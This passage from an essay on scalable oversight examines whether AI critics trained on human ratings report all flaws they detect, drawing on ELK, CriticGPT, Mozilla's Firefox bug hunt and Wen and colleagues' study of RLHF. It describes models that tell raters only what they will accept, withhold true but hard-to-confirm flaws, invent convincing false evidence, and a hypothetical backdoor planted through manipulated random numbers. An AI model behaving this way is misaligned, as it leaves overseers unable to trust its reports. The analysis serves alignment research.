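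Two reporters would do equally well in that training. The *direct translator* translates what the predictor has inferred into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage. The two give the same answers in training as long as people's training answers are all correct. But when a plan fools the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

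| | The vault | The critic |
|---|---|---|
| What people see | Camera footage | The answer and the critic's comments |
| Truthful policy | Direct translator | Full reporting |
| Policy that fits people's judgement | Human simulator | Acceptable reporting |
| Where the two differ | Tampering that people cannot detect | Flaws that raters cannot confirm |

The parallel is imperfect in a way that favours critics. The human simulator is limited to what a person would conclude from the footage, but a critic can give the rater an argument to check. The rater may therefore accept a comment about something she would never have noticed on her own.

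The critic's problem is also harder because the underlying model may not know about the flaw. Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a failure of the reporter only if the model "knows" better, meaning that its own predictions depend on the unreported information. If a critic misses the storage service's upgrade failure because the underlying model never worked it out, getting the model to report everything it knows would not be enough.

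#### Letting the person who tampered label the result

Two and a half years before the CriticGPT work appeared, Christiano and colleagues considered a remedy much like its inserted bugs. In their version, a trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool other people who are watching. The operator, not the observers, then supplies the training answers.

This helps because the operator knows the trick. Suppose there are a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer considers numbers 12, 17 and 90, rules them out, and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer, so it does worse in training than the direct translator.

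Inserted bugs can have the same effect on a critic. For example, a rater who has the engineer's note about the deleted wait in the storage service can reward a comment on a flaw outside *V*. A critic that reported only what a rater could confirm without such notes would lose reward on these bugs.

But this remedy does not rule out another reporter, which checks for all hundred weaknesses that a person could have thought of. It agrees with the operator except when the predictor has missed the trick, and in those cases the direct translator is wrong too, so training still gives the direct translator no advantage. Outside training, this reporter would miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that people have not discovered.

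The corresponding critic reports any flaw that a person could have planted or confirmed. If *A* is the set of flaws that people can author, the ambiguity now concerns flaws outside both *A* and *V*. The storage service's upgrade failure could be one of these, because an engineer who does not understand how forty components interact cannot plant a flaw that depends on that interaction. Inserted bugs are therefore useful because they give the developers evidence about more flaws, but not about those outside both sets.

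Christiano and colleagues argue that the pattern repeats if AI assistants first teach the operator new science. People would then understand more tricks, but ordinary training might still give the predictor knowledge more easily than assistants could teach it to people.

#### What a counterexample establishes

Their method works like a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which it would fail. The situation has to be consistent and plausible but not likely, because Christiano and colleagues want strategies that work in the worst case. They worry that a method that works for human-level AI may stop working soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another.

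A counterexample of this kind shows that a critic could learn acceptable reporting from perfect training data, but not how likely that is. Christiano and colleagues say only that it is not obvious which reporter training would find, and they think it plausible at first sight that the reporter would generalise honestly. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a popular account of the problem, says that the AI might as well flip a coin. But equal rewards do not make the policies equally likely, because other features of training may heavily favour one of them.

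### Which policy is training more likely to produce?

Christiano described the optimistic view in an earlier post, *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. He calls the honest policy "intended" and the alternative "instrumental", because a model that follows the alternative answers well only to score well. Optimists hope there is some simple way to translate what a model has worked out into ordinary language, so that training produces honest answering before anything more devious. Christiano reports that a large fraction of the optimistic machine learning researchers he had talked to expected something like this, while many alignment researchers were very sceptical of the whole project.

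Christiano himself had long avoided relying on honest generalisation because he feared that training would produce the instrumental policy. He says he disagrees with the sceptics mainly about method. He wants to find the simplest case in which the problem is hard before concluding that it is hard.

#### Simplicity

Christiano and colleagues make the simplicity argument more specific. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about the whole scene, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary relating the predictor's concepts to human ones. Penalising complexity during training should therefore favour the translator.

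Christiano and colleagues object that the size of the dictionary depends on the predictor. If the predictor represents a room in terms of physical fields, the translator has to get from fields to atoms, from atoms to molecules, and eventually to the number of people present. A predictor with a larger and stranger picture of the world needs a longer dictionary, but a model of human reasoning stays the same size, so past some point the simulator is simpler than the translator. They do not think the fields example is realistic, but they consider it plausible that translation is already complex for existing models.

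Simplicity seems to favour full reporting over withholding, because a critic that detects every flaw and withholds the ones a rater would reject needs everything that a fully reporting critic needs, plus a model of the rater. But acceptable reporting doesn't require withholding. A critic could learn to recognise only the kinds of flaw that people plant and accept, such as a text comparison in a path check. That may well be easier to learn than a general ability to work out how a program can fail.

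Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising computing time. The direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, while the human simulator has to infer each time what a person would conclude. The penalty works only if the human simulator needs enough computing time on the training cases, and the researchers could not rule out that cleverly chosen cases would ensure this.

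They also consider looking for inconsistencies. If two scenes are almost identical but the tampering is obvious in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that scene is shown to report just what people can see. A critic could be tested similarly with two versions of a program that have the same flaw, one of them written so that a rater could confirm it. A critic that reported the flaw only in that version would appear to have learned to report only what raters can confirm, but the clearer version might instead have made the flaw easier for the critic to find.

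#### Pre-training

A critic is also pretrained on an enormous amount of text, including security advisories and bug reports by specialists who may have spent weeks confirming one flaw, far longer than a contractor spends on a critique. The model may therefore have learned to accurately describe a much wider range of flaws than raters can confirm, and critic training may only need to elicit that ability. ChatGPT's results without critic training are consistent with this.

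Leike gave Filan an encouraging example of a model generalising beyond its training data. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, could follow them in other languages even though its fine-tuning examples were almost all in English. In a discouraging example, developers had trained ChatGPT to refuse certain requests, such as help with a crime, but users could get round this by asking it to play a role. Leike said he did not know why one behaviour had carried over and the other had not, and he didn't think anyone did. His team hoped to make models generalise reliably from problems people can supervise to harder ones, but he said they had not proven that this works.

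Pre-training could just as well favour the other policy. In his post, Christiano points out that if an AI system already has to predict people, it can reuse that machinery to produce answers they will approve of, whereas it may have to build new machinery to express its own conclusions. Language models fit this description closely because their pre-training consists largely of predicting what people write. Leike mentioned a related hypothesis, that a pre-trained model is a collection of personas. If so, a developer who tried to extract the model's best judgement might get only one persona's opinion. A critic might, for example, take on the persona of a competent code reviewer and report only what such a reviewer would notice.

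The specialists' reports are also limited, because they describe flaws that somebody eventually confirmed. They can help a critic get beyond a hurried rater's *V*, but it is less clear that they can help it get beyond what any person could confirm.

These arguments show that a developer who expects full reporting is assuming something about how models generalise, and that high scores on confirmable flaws don't test that assumption. They don't justify claiming that transfer is unlikely. Simplicity and pre-training could each plausibly favour either policy, and how critics behave on harder flaws is better evidence than either consideration.

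### When silence earns more than a true report

The argument for active discouragement applies when the training answers do contain flaws outside *V*. If a critic reports one of these flaws, the rater cannot confirm it. If the rater rejects the comment, full reporting earns less reward than acceptable reporting, and training pushes the critic away from full reporting.

The vault example has the same feature. Christiano and colleagues note that if people ever make a mistake in the training answers, the human simulator has the advantage because it reproduces the mistake. They mostly set such errors aside, since they see many plausible ways to reduce them and think the problem is hard even without them. Setting them aside is less safe when the model being trained is a critic. McAleese and colleagues list two drawbacks of rating critiques of unmodified answers. Contractors may struggle to check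 obscure claims, so a critic may be marked down for reporting a real but obscure problem. They may also struggle to notice important problems that a critique leaves out, so the critic may not be penalized for the omission.

#### A worked example

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a critic is considering a comment and is 90% sure that the flaw is real. If the rater accepts the comment, the critic earns 1. If the rater rejects it, the critic loses 0.5. Saying nothing earns 0. Raters always reject false claims, and they accept true ones with a probability *a* that depends on how hard the flaw is to confirm. The chance of acceptance is then 0.9 × *a*, and the expected reward is

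*0.9a × 1 − (1 − 0.9a) × 0.5.*

If raters accept a flaw 95% of the time when it is real, the critic's overall chance of acceptance is 0.855, and its expected reward for reporting the flaw is 0.855 − 0.145 × 0.5, or about +0.78. If they accept it only 20% of the time when it is real, the chance falls to 0.18 and the expected reward to 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.5 = −0.23. The critic is equally sure of both flaws, but it does better to report the first and say nothing about the second. Reporting breaks even when raters accept real flaws about 37% of the time.

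Making the critic better at detecting flaws hardly changes this, because the loss comes almost entirely from the rater's doubt. Even if the critic were certain of the hard-to-confirm flaw, its expected reward for reporting it would still be −0.20.

The calculation applies to claims that raters judge for themselves. If the rater has a description of an inserted bug, they will almost certainly accept a correct comment about it, however obscure the bug, and the expected reward rises to about +0.85. But if the critic notices a different, natural flaw in the same program, the rater has no description of it and the original numbers apply.

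The calculation simplifies how critics are actually trained. McAleese and colleagues had contractors rank whole critiques, so a comment that a rater disbelieved could lower the ranking of a critique that also identified the inserted bug. The calculation predicts that a critic trained on such rankings will become cautious, as CriticGPT did. But CriticGPT's caution only weakly supports the calculation, because a critic should also become cautious if many of its doubtful claims are false.

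#### Changing the penalty

The obvious reply is that developers can lower the penalty. With a penalty of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the comment with an 18% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.2, or about +0.02, so reporting the flaw is now slightly better than leaving it out.

Under the new penalty, the critic also earns expected reward for reporting much weaker suspicions. Suppose it thinks a comment is only 25% likely to be right, so that three out of four such comments would be false alarms. If raters accept that kind of flaw 95% of the time when it is real, the comment's expected reward was −0.14 under the old penalty and is about +0.09 under the new one.

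The expected reward depends only on the chance that raters accept a comment. A comment has an 18% chance of acceptance when the critic is 90% sure the flaw is real and raters would accept a real flaw of that kind 20% of the time. The chance is about the same when the critic is only 19% sure but raters would accept the flaw 95% of the time, so no penalty can give the first comment a higher expected reward. Lowering the penalty makes the critic report more flaws of every kind, as does raising the length bonus in CriticGPT's search.

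The example so far assumes that raters never accept a false claim. Suppose instead that they accept a certain kind of persuasive false alarm 40% of the time. With the original penalty, that comment earns 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = +0.10, even if the critic knows it is false, while the hard-to-confirm true report still earns −0.23. Filan worried about such pseudo-critiques. Saunders and colleagues also list as a limitation that raters may be unable to distinguish a misleading critique of a good answer from a good critique of a poor one.

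#### Separating "wrong" from "unsure"

Developers could do better by treating claims a rater refuted differently from claims she could not settle. McAleese and colleagues' form let contractors answer "I'm unsure" when asked whether a critique contained a fake problem, but the reward model learned from their overall rankings. Suppose that unsettled claims earn 0, and that the rater always refutes a false claim but either confirms a true one or fails to settle it. The expected reward for the critic that is 90% sure of its hard-to-confirm flaw is now 0.18 − 0.1 × 0.5 = +0.13, so it should report the flaw.

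This depends on raters being able to refute obscure false claims, and there is little reason to expect that of people who cannot confirm obscure true ones. If raters leave the false claims unsettled too, a comment with only a 10% chance of being true has an expected reward of 0.1 × 0.2 = +0.02. The critic can then gain by adding obscure complaints that nobody can disprove.

In a discussion under his post, Christiano mentions a similar proposal for question-answering models, which was to learn when one answer is unambiguously worse than another and train only against those worse answers. He adds that it still had a lot of problems. Rewarding unusual answers can also fail. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, in the hope of favouring those that actually use the predictor's knowledge. The counterexample is a reporter that uses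 the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits what people can see. A critic rewarded for unusual comments could likewise pick at random among flaws that a rater could not rule out.

Developers could instead train the reward model only on claims that raters had settled, so that raters' doubts would no longer count against obscure true reports. The model might then score the remaining claims by whether they are true, which is the kind of generalisation that Leike hoped for. But it might equally score them by whether a rater would find them acceptable. If the raters were right about the settled claims, both ways of scoring would give the same results on the training data.

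## Flaws that are hard to find but easy to confirm

Developers would have fewer unsettled claims to worry about if critics helped raters to settle them. A critic can attach evidence to a comment, and evidence is often much easier to check than to discover. In 1769 the mathematician Leonhard Euler conjectured that two, three or four fifth powers of positive whole numbers can never add up to another fifth power. The conjecture stood for almost two centuries, until a computer search turned up

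*27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.*

Anyone with a calculator can check that both sides equal 61,917,364,224, and can see that the conjecture is false without knowing how the search worked.

Raters who reward only the flaws they can confirm might still train a critic that finds flaws no person would have found. This is the best reply to the argument that critic training stops at what people can confirm. *V*, the set of flaws a rater can confirm, depends partly on what the critic gives the rater. In the earlier worked example, a critic lost reward by reporting a flaw that raters seldom accepted. If the critic attaches a failing test and acceptance rises to 95%, the expected reward rises from −0.23 to +0.78. Training then favours critics that are good at producing evidence, and there is no obvious reason for that skill to stop at the human level.

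The reply works only for flaws that have such evidence, and some kinds of flaw have much better evidence than others.

### Five flaws and the evidence for them

Suppose page 140 of a 200-page proof contains the line 17 × 23 = 381. Once a critic points to the line, anyone can check that the product is 391. Whether the error matters depends on how the proof uses the product. If the next step requires it to be below 400, the author can correct the digit and the proof still holds. If the next step requires it to be below 385, the proof fails as written, and only someone who understands the argument can judge whether it can be repaired.

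A memory error in old code supports the reply even better. In languages such as C, programmers manage memory themselves, and a program may keep using a piece of memory after giving it up. The error can stay hidden for decades if it needs a rare sequence of events. The evidence is an input that produces that sequence. A machine can check it by running the program on that input under a tool such as AddressSanitizer, which reports when a program accesses memory it shouldn't. The rater therefore doesn't need to understand the code.

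For a bug spread over many files, such as the storage service's upgrade failure, the critic could write a script that runs the service in a simulator, starts an upgrade and shows one customer receiving another's file. The engineers would no longer have to follow an explanation involving forty components, but they would have to trust that the service, and not a mistake in the script, misplaced the file. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) acknowledged that proving a bug in a large codebase may take a complicated test case, and that the evaluator may then need another assistant to find bugs in the test.

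The evidence is weaker when a policy analysis leaves something out. For example, an analysis might recommend a rent subsidy without considering that landlords may raise rents in response. Anyone can confirm the omission by reading the document. Whether it undermines the recommendation depends on how much rents would rise, and economists could study similar subsidies and still disagree about that. Leike himself doubted in the talk that people have a good system for working out which economic policies are good. Raters also can't reward every confirmed omission, because every analysis omits something and a critic could keep listing irrelevant gaps.

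The reply is weakest when a plan's harm appears years later. Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) discusses an example from Christiano and colleagues in which an AI system designs a drug by predicting its effects on the body but cannot explain how it works. Human trials would not reveal very slow-acting side effects. Doctors could eventually confirm the harm from patients' illnesses, but far too late to reward the critic that warned of it. The critic might offer earlier evidence, such as a measurement showing that the drug builds up in the liver. A toxicologist could repeat the measurement but would still have to predict whether the build-up would cause illness.

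### Old bugs in Firefox

The reply's most impressive real example also involves memory errors. In 2026 Mozilla's engineers searched the Firefox browser for security bugs with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then available only to selected organisations. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the model identified 271 bugs that the engineers fixed in Firefox 150. They rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating generally means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the bug.

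Many people had already had the chance to find these bugs. One was 15 years old and depended on unusual conditions in distant parts of the browser, and another was 20 years old. A third was in code that researchers inside and outside Mozilla had fuzzed extensively, meaning they had run it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs.

Mozilla had earlier asked models such as GPT-4 to read risky code without running it, but they raised too many false alarms for the method to be practical at scale. In the newer system, the model can write test cases and run them. In essence, it is told that a particular part of the code contains a bug and asked to find the bug and demonstrate it with a test. The system can then discard suspected bugs that it cannot reproduce. Engineers sort the remaining reports, remove duplicates and fix the bugs. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

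Mozilla bases most severity ratings on recognisable symptoms of a memory error, without building a working attack. These symptoms show that the program misuses memory, but not that an attacker could take over a computer. Firefox has several layers of defence, so an attacker would usually need to combine several bugs.

The results are strong evidence that a model can find flaws that experts have missed for years and give people the means to confirm them. They are weaker evidence about how the model's skill compares with that of human reviewers, because nobody had reviewers search the same files to the same extent. They also don't show that training a critic on ratings produced the ability, because Mozilla used a general model with tools.

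There is also a selection effect, because if the model noticed a real flaw but could not build a test for it, the system might discard the report as readily as a false alarm. Not every published report fits that pattern, though. In one, a trusted part of Firefox would process an image from a less trusted part, which would be dangerous only if the image software also had a flaw. Recognising that problem took reasoning about which inputs to trust, which Mozilla describes as difficult to automate.

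#### How many reports were false alarms?

Mozilla does not give a false-alarm rate for Firefox. The essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) criticized Anthropic's first announcement for a similar omission. The announcement featured a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system but did not include how often the model had flagged correct code.

Better figures exist for Anthropic's scans of open-source software. The company pays six outside security firms to reproduce its models' findings and decide whether each is a real vulnerability. According to Anthropic's dashboard (2026), the models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities by 2 November 2026. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, for a false-alarm rate of 5.8%. The confirmed findings include bugs that others had already reported and bugs that the software's maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic warns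 that the firms sometimes make mistakes.

The firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic prioritizes those that look most serious. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports a warning from the security company Echo, about similar figures from May, that the reviewed findings were probably not a random sample. The share of all candidates that are real could range from 16%, if every unreviewed one is false, to 99%, if every unreviewed one is genuine. Neither extreme is likely, but the true share can't be worked out from the 94.2%.

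The results were much worse for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recounts that of five findings in curl, one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. Five findings are too few to infer much about the overall rate, and Garrity works for a company that sells vulnerability data.

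The models were much less reliable about how serious a flaw was. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 1,752 findings that Mythos had rated high or critical. Reviewers accepted 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical. Help Net Security describes a bug in the program Temporal Server that the model rated critical. The maintainers rated it low because an attacker would need to already have a privileged internal credential. As with the slip on page 140, the evidence showed whether there was an error but not how much it mattered.

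### Why no failing test proves a program correct

One valid counterexample proves that a program is flawed, but no comparably short piece of evidence proves that it is correct, because a correct program has to work on every input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 18 billion billion. A computer testing a billion per second would need about 585 years to try them all, but given one failing input, it could prove the function wrong in an instant.

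Testers can sample the inputs instead. If 3,000 randomly chosen inputs produce no failure, the testers can be about 95% confident that the function fails on fewer than one input in a thousand. That may be good enough for a program that receives random inputs, but it offers little protection from an attacker who picks the worst one. One of the Firefox bugs appeared only in tables with more than 65,535 rows, and fuzzing had missed it for years.

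A formal proof can cover every input at once, and a program can check it, but it only establishes the property that somebody wrote down. Suppose a programmer proves that the earlier file function only opens paths whose text begins with "/safedir" after `abspath`. The proof would be valid, and the function would still open "/safedir-old/salaries.txt". To prove the right property, the programmer would have to think of sibling folders first. For a policy analysis or a drug, nobody knows how to write down everything that could be wrong.

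This limits what evidence can do for a critic's training. A developer can reward the critic for every bug it demonstrates, which encourages it to keep looking. But when the critic stops, the developer can't tell whether no flaws remain or only none that it can demonstrate. Even after its success with Firefox, Mozilla says it has not found all the browser's hidden bugs. Better evidence lets developers confirm more flaws, but there is still a confirmation limit.

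### When raters accept the wrong answer

The reply also assumes that raters judge evidence correctly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens to people's judgement when a model is trained to win their approval. They used small question-answering models rather than critics, but a critic trained on ratings has the same incentive to convince raters.

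In the first task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote programs for difficult coding problems. The researchers had independent checks on both tasks: answers from people who had read the passages without a time limit, and an average of 34 tests per program. They recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge the model's outputs, and compared their judgements of outputs from before and after RLHF. The readers had three minutes for each answer. The programmers had ten minutes for each program, and could run it and write tests.

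For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots' answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. They based this on a pilot study in which people checked a program with 2.4 simple tests on average.

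| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved of their outputs more often. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so its increases can't come from a change in which questions the model failed.

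People judged the trained model's outputs less accurately, but not because they tried less. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Its arguments contained more convincing fabricated evidence and fewer contradictions. Its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests that a person wrote. In one example, its program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The program the model wrote before training passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

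The programming result mainly shows that passing tests are weak evidence. The students had to decide whether a program was free of bugs, which a handful of passing tests could not establish. Judging a failing test that somebody else had supplied would have been easier. The reading result raises more concern about critics, because people accepted made-up quotations and statistics, and a critic could also make a false alarm convincing by inventing a line from a manual. Three minutes was much too short to read the whole passage carefully, though, so people might have caught many of the inventions with more time.

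The researchers also rewarded models directly for correct answers. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. Developers who want to reward a critic for evidence should therefore have a machine run the test or look up the quotation where possible, rather than rely on a rater's impression that the evidence is sound.

### Leike's case that evaluation is easier than generation

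Leike bases much of his optimism about scalable oversight on the broader principle that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he gives examples from many fields. Most computer scientists believe that many problems have solutions that are easier to check than to find. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build.

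His most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more, while four reviewers might spend twelve hours on it between them. Yet when separate committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, but they would have agreed on 62.5% if each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random. Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were correct, since two committees may be misled by the same appealing mistake.

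Many of Leike's examples involve choosing the better of two things or reading a score. Supervising a superhuman output may require people to establish that it has no serious flaw, which is much harder. In his talk, Leike pointed out that people can verify each bug an assistant finds in a codebase and still not know about every bug in it. His principle is most convincing when people only have to confirm a flaw that a critic has already found.

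Leike himself gives exceptions. It is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a signature is genuine, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to recognise one in encrypted data. Work designed to deceive may also be unusually hard to evaluate. He imagines a malicious AI system that writes training code and plants a backdoor by secretly manipulating the code's source of random numbers. A reviewer who did not know this was possible would miss it.

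Another exception is code that might attack the computer that tests it. Reviewers have to read such code before running it, and Leike concedes that rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. Mozilla's method depends on running the code, so it would lose much of its advantage here unless reviewers had a test environment they were sure the code could not escape.

Another objection is that an AI system may be right or wrong for reasons it cannot put into words. Leike gives the example of a program that relies on a large number being prime, when the model that wrote it has only an "intuition" for this. To prove the model wrong, a critic might have to find a divisor, which could be extremely difficult. Leike proposes counting the lack of evidence that the number is prime as a flaw. A critic can point this out, and people can confirm it and reject the program, whether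 or not the intuition was correct.

This is a good answer where people can tolerate being strict. Nobody has to demonstrate the flaw, because anyone can see that a justification is missing. But the rule also rejects sound work, and Leike accepts that this drawback could be substantial. A health service that applied it to the drug would reject the drug whether it was a cure or a slow poison. The manager would have to refuse the storage service, even if it had no serious bugs, until it came with a proof or was simple enough to check.

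Leike thinks the principle needs to hold only for certain work, above all research on how to align AI systems. He argues that if people could not evaluate such research more easily than they could produce it, a human who solved the problem could not convince anyone else. That is a fair point about human research, but human researchers do not usually produce thousands of proposals and keep the ones reviewers like best. Training an AI system on reviewers' approval does something close to that, and Wen and colleagues' results suggest that it would make the reviewers less reliable.

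Leike says developers should try hard not to fill these gaps by trusting that a model's good behaviour will generalise to work they cannot evaluate, because they would be "flying blind" and might not notice when the generalisation stopped working. But a manager who uses a critic to look for flaws that have no checkable evidence has to rely on generalisation.

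## Does critic skill carry over to natural and harder flaws?

A critic's skill has to generalise in two directions before the manager can rely on it. Contractors train the critic largely on bugs they inserted, but she wants it to find flaws her model produced by itself. Going from inserted flaws to natural flaws of similar difficulty is a *sideways shift*. She also wants it to find flaws that no rater could have confirmed during training, which requires an *upward shift*.

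Suppose contractors train a critic on file functions in which they replaced `realpath` with `abspath`. If the critic then notices the flawed `startswith` check that GPT-4 wrote by itself, its skill has carried over to a natural flaw of similar difficulty, since a rater can confirm either flaw in a few minutes. Its skill has carried over to a harder flaw if it correctly reports the storage service's upgrade failure.

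Evidence that a critic's skill carries over to natural flaws is not evidence that it carries over to harder ones, or vice versa. A critic might find every natural flaw that raters can confirm but miss all those they can't. It might also find well-hidden bugs of a kind it has practised on but miss simple bugs of other kinds, much as CriticGPT learned to ignore types of error that contractors seldom inserted. Experiments often test both kinds of carry-over at once, because natural flaws tend to differ from inserted ones in difficulty as well as in kind.

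### From inserted flaws to natural ones

The closest comparison of inserted and natural flaws comes from hardware design. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested twelve language models as reviewers of Verilog, a language engineers use to describe digital circuits. Each model read a specification and one module of code, then judged the module correct or buggy without running it. Simulations had already shown which modules were correct.

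For 42 of the designs, Mahmud had a correct module and two buggy ones. One contained a synthetic bug, made by changing a single operator, such as flipping a comparison. The other was a language model's failed attempt to write the module. Twelve reviewers judged each module, which gave 504 verdicts on each kind of bug. They missed the language model's bug in 28 verdicts (5.6%) and the synthetic bug in 9 (1.8%). They rejected the correct modules about equally often in both comparisons (22% and 21%). Testing these reviewers only on synthetic bugs would therefore have underestimated their miss rate on the language model's bugs by a factor of three. Mahmud suggests that a flipped comparison is easier to notice because it is one odd symbol, while a model's own mistake is surrounded by code that the model generated to look right.

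Even so, the reviewers caught about 94% of the real bugs, and a few especially hard ones among the 42 could account for many of the 28 misses. The comparison uses the same design for both kinds of bug but doesn't control for their difficulty, so it can't show whether real bugs are harder because they are natural. CriticGPT's contractors also worked to get bugs past an existing critic, which should have made those bugs subtler than a flipped comparison operator. Mahmud tested general-purpose models, so the results bear on how much tests with synthetic bugs overstate recall, not on whether training on inserted bugs helps a critic find natural ones. CriticGPT's improvement on human-detected bugs is still the most direct evidence on training.

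A low rate of missed bugs can also be misleading. On the full set of 114 designs, GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the bugs, but it rejected 58.8% of the correct modules. A reviewer that rejects most code will catch most bugs, even if its reasons are wrong. Mahmud therefore had other models compare the explanations with the real defects, and a person checked every explanation the models labelled as describing a nonexistent defect. Overall, 94% of the successful detections named the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse, calling 74% of the buggy modules buggy but correctly explaining only 41% of them.

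The oracle for natural flaws can also be wrong. Mahmud found that six of the original 120 "buggy" modules were equivalent to the correct ones and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six accounted for half of the apparent misses. Most reviewers had appeared to miss 30–50% of one code generator's bugs, but after Mahmud removed three faulty items, nine of the twelve reviewers missed none.

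#### Errors that hidden tests expose

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports much worse results on natural errors in Python. It used 110 short functions written by Claude Haiku 4.5 that passed the tests the model could see but failed a hidden test suite. GPT-5.6 Terra audited each function eight times. A single audit flagged 10.7% of the defective functions on average. Over eight audits, 30.0% of the defective functions were flagged at least once, but so were 16.0% of correct functions. A flag counted even if the auditor's complaint was wrong, so the share of bugs it correctly identified may be lower.

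These functions had already passed one set of tests, so the easier errors had been filtered out. Some of the remaining errors may not have been recognisable to a reader. In the first part of the study, three families of auditors failed to flag 57 of the 110 functions in any reading. Two models later judged that, in 44 of those cases, the written specification did not determine the behaviour that the hidden tests required. That proportion is uncertain because one of the two models was the agent that had run the experiments, and Dong had not planned the analysis in advance. If it is roughly right, many of the misses were due more to unclear specifications than to the auditors' lack of skill.

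Dong also tested the auditor on scientific code, using SciCode, a collection of research problems divided into steps, with numerical tests written by scientists. When the auditor's instructions opened with the whole problem, at least one of eight readings flagged 87.7% of defective steps and 68.7% of correct ones. The auditor sometimes objected that a step did not solve the whole problem. Dong then rewrote the instructions to ask only about the step, leaving the programs unchanged, and the figures fell to 72.8% and 36.0%. With a single reading they were 61.7% and 19.8%, so the auditor could tell defective code from correct code to some extent. Again, the tests may not be entirely reliable, because an outside audit of SciCode found some that reject correct solutions.

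Mahmud's and Dong's results are both sensitive to the wording of the task and the quality of the oracle. A developer could mistake either effect for critic skill failing to carry over.

### Making inserted bugs more natural

If natural flaws differ from inserted ones, developers can try to make the inserted ones more natural. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 create bugs by accident. They gave it an existing software project and told it to add a feature without breaking anything. If the project's own tests failed afterwards, they kept the result as a bug. For comparison, they told the same agent to introduce bugs on purpose.

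The accidental bugs came from much larger changes, averaging about 4,400 tokens across 4.2 files, compared with 435 tokens across 1.3 files for the deliberate ones. They were also more varied, and their mix of types was closer to that in real projects. Most of the deliberate bugs fell into a few categories, including mistakes about whether two variables share the same data, like the one in the tampered `n_lists`. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 41.4% of the accidental bugs and 54.6% of the deliberate ones. GPT-5 also repaired a smaller share of the accidental bugs, but the older GPT-4o repaired a slightly larger share of them.

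Sonwane and colleagues then trained models to repair bugs. Training on examples based on accidental bugs improved performance on real problems by about 2% more than training on the other kinds, with about half as much data. This suggests that the origin of a bug matters for training, but repairing differs from critiquing because a repair agent starts with a report of the symptoms, while a critic has to decide whether anything is wrong.

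In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead collected 13,407 real bug fixes from 688 projects and reversed them, so that each example started with the corrected code and ended with the bug. They then trained a small model on these examples to introduce similar bugs into other programs. In a second version, the model described a change in ordinary language, and another model made the change without being told that the change should cause a bug.

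Three software engineers compared the synthetic bugs with real ones and chose which they would be more likely to meet at work. They chose the synthetic bug 55.9% of the time for the first version and 61.2% for the second. These results mainly show that the engineers could not recognize the synthetic bugs as artificial, since synthetic bugs can't be more realistic than real ones.

But the synthetic bugs were much harder to repair than the real ones. Four coding agents fixed 17–37% of the second version's bugs, compared with 70–97% of those in SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real bugs. Some of that gap may exist because the agents had seen the real fixes, which are public, or because the synthetic bugs had less informative descriptions. Even so, a critic trained on synthetic bugs and then used on real ones would face bugs that differ in difficulty as well as in kind.

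#### Could a model insert bugs beyond the human limit?

Both methods keep a bug only if it makes a previously passing test fail. The failing test shows that the bug is real, so nobody has to understand the change that caused it. An agent adding a feature to the storage service might alter forty components and cause an upgrade failure that no engineer could have planned. If a simulator then shows one customer receiving another's file, the developers know that the change introduced a flaw.

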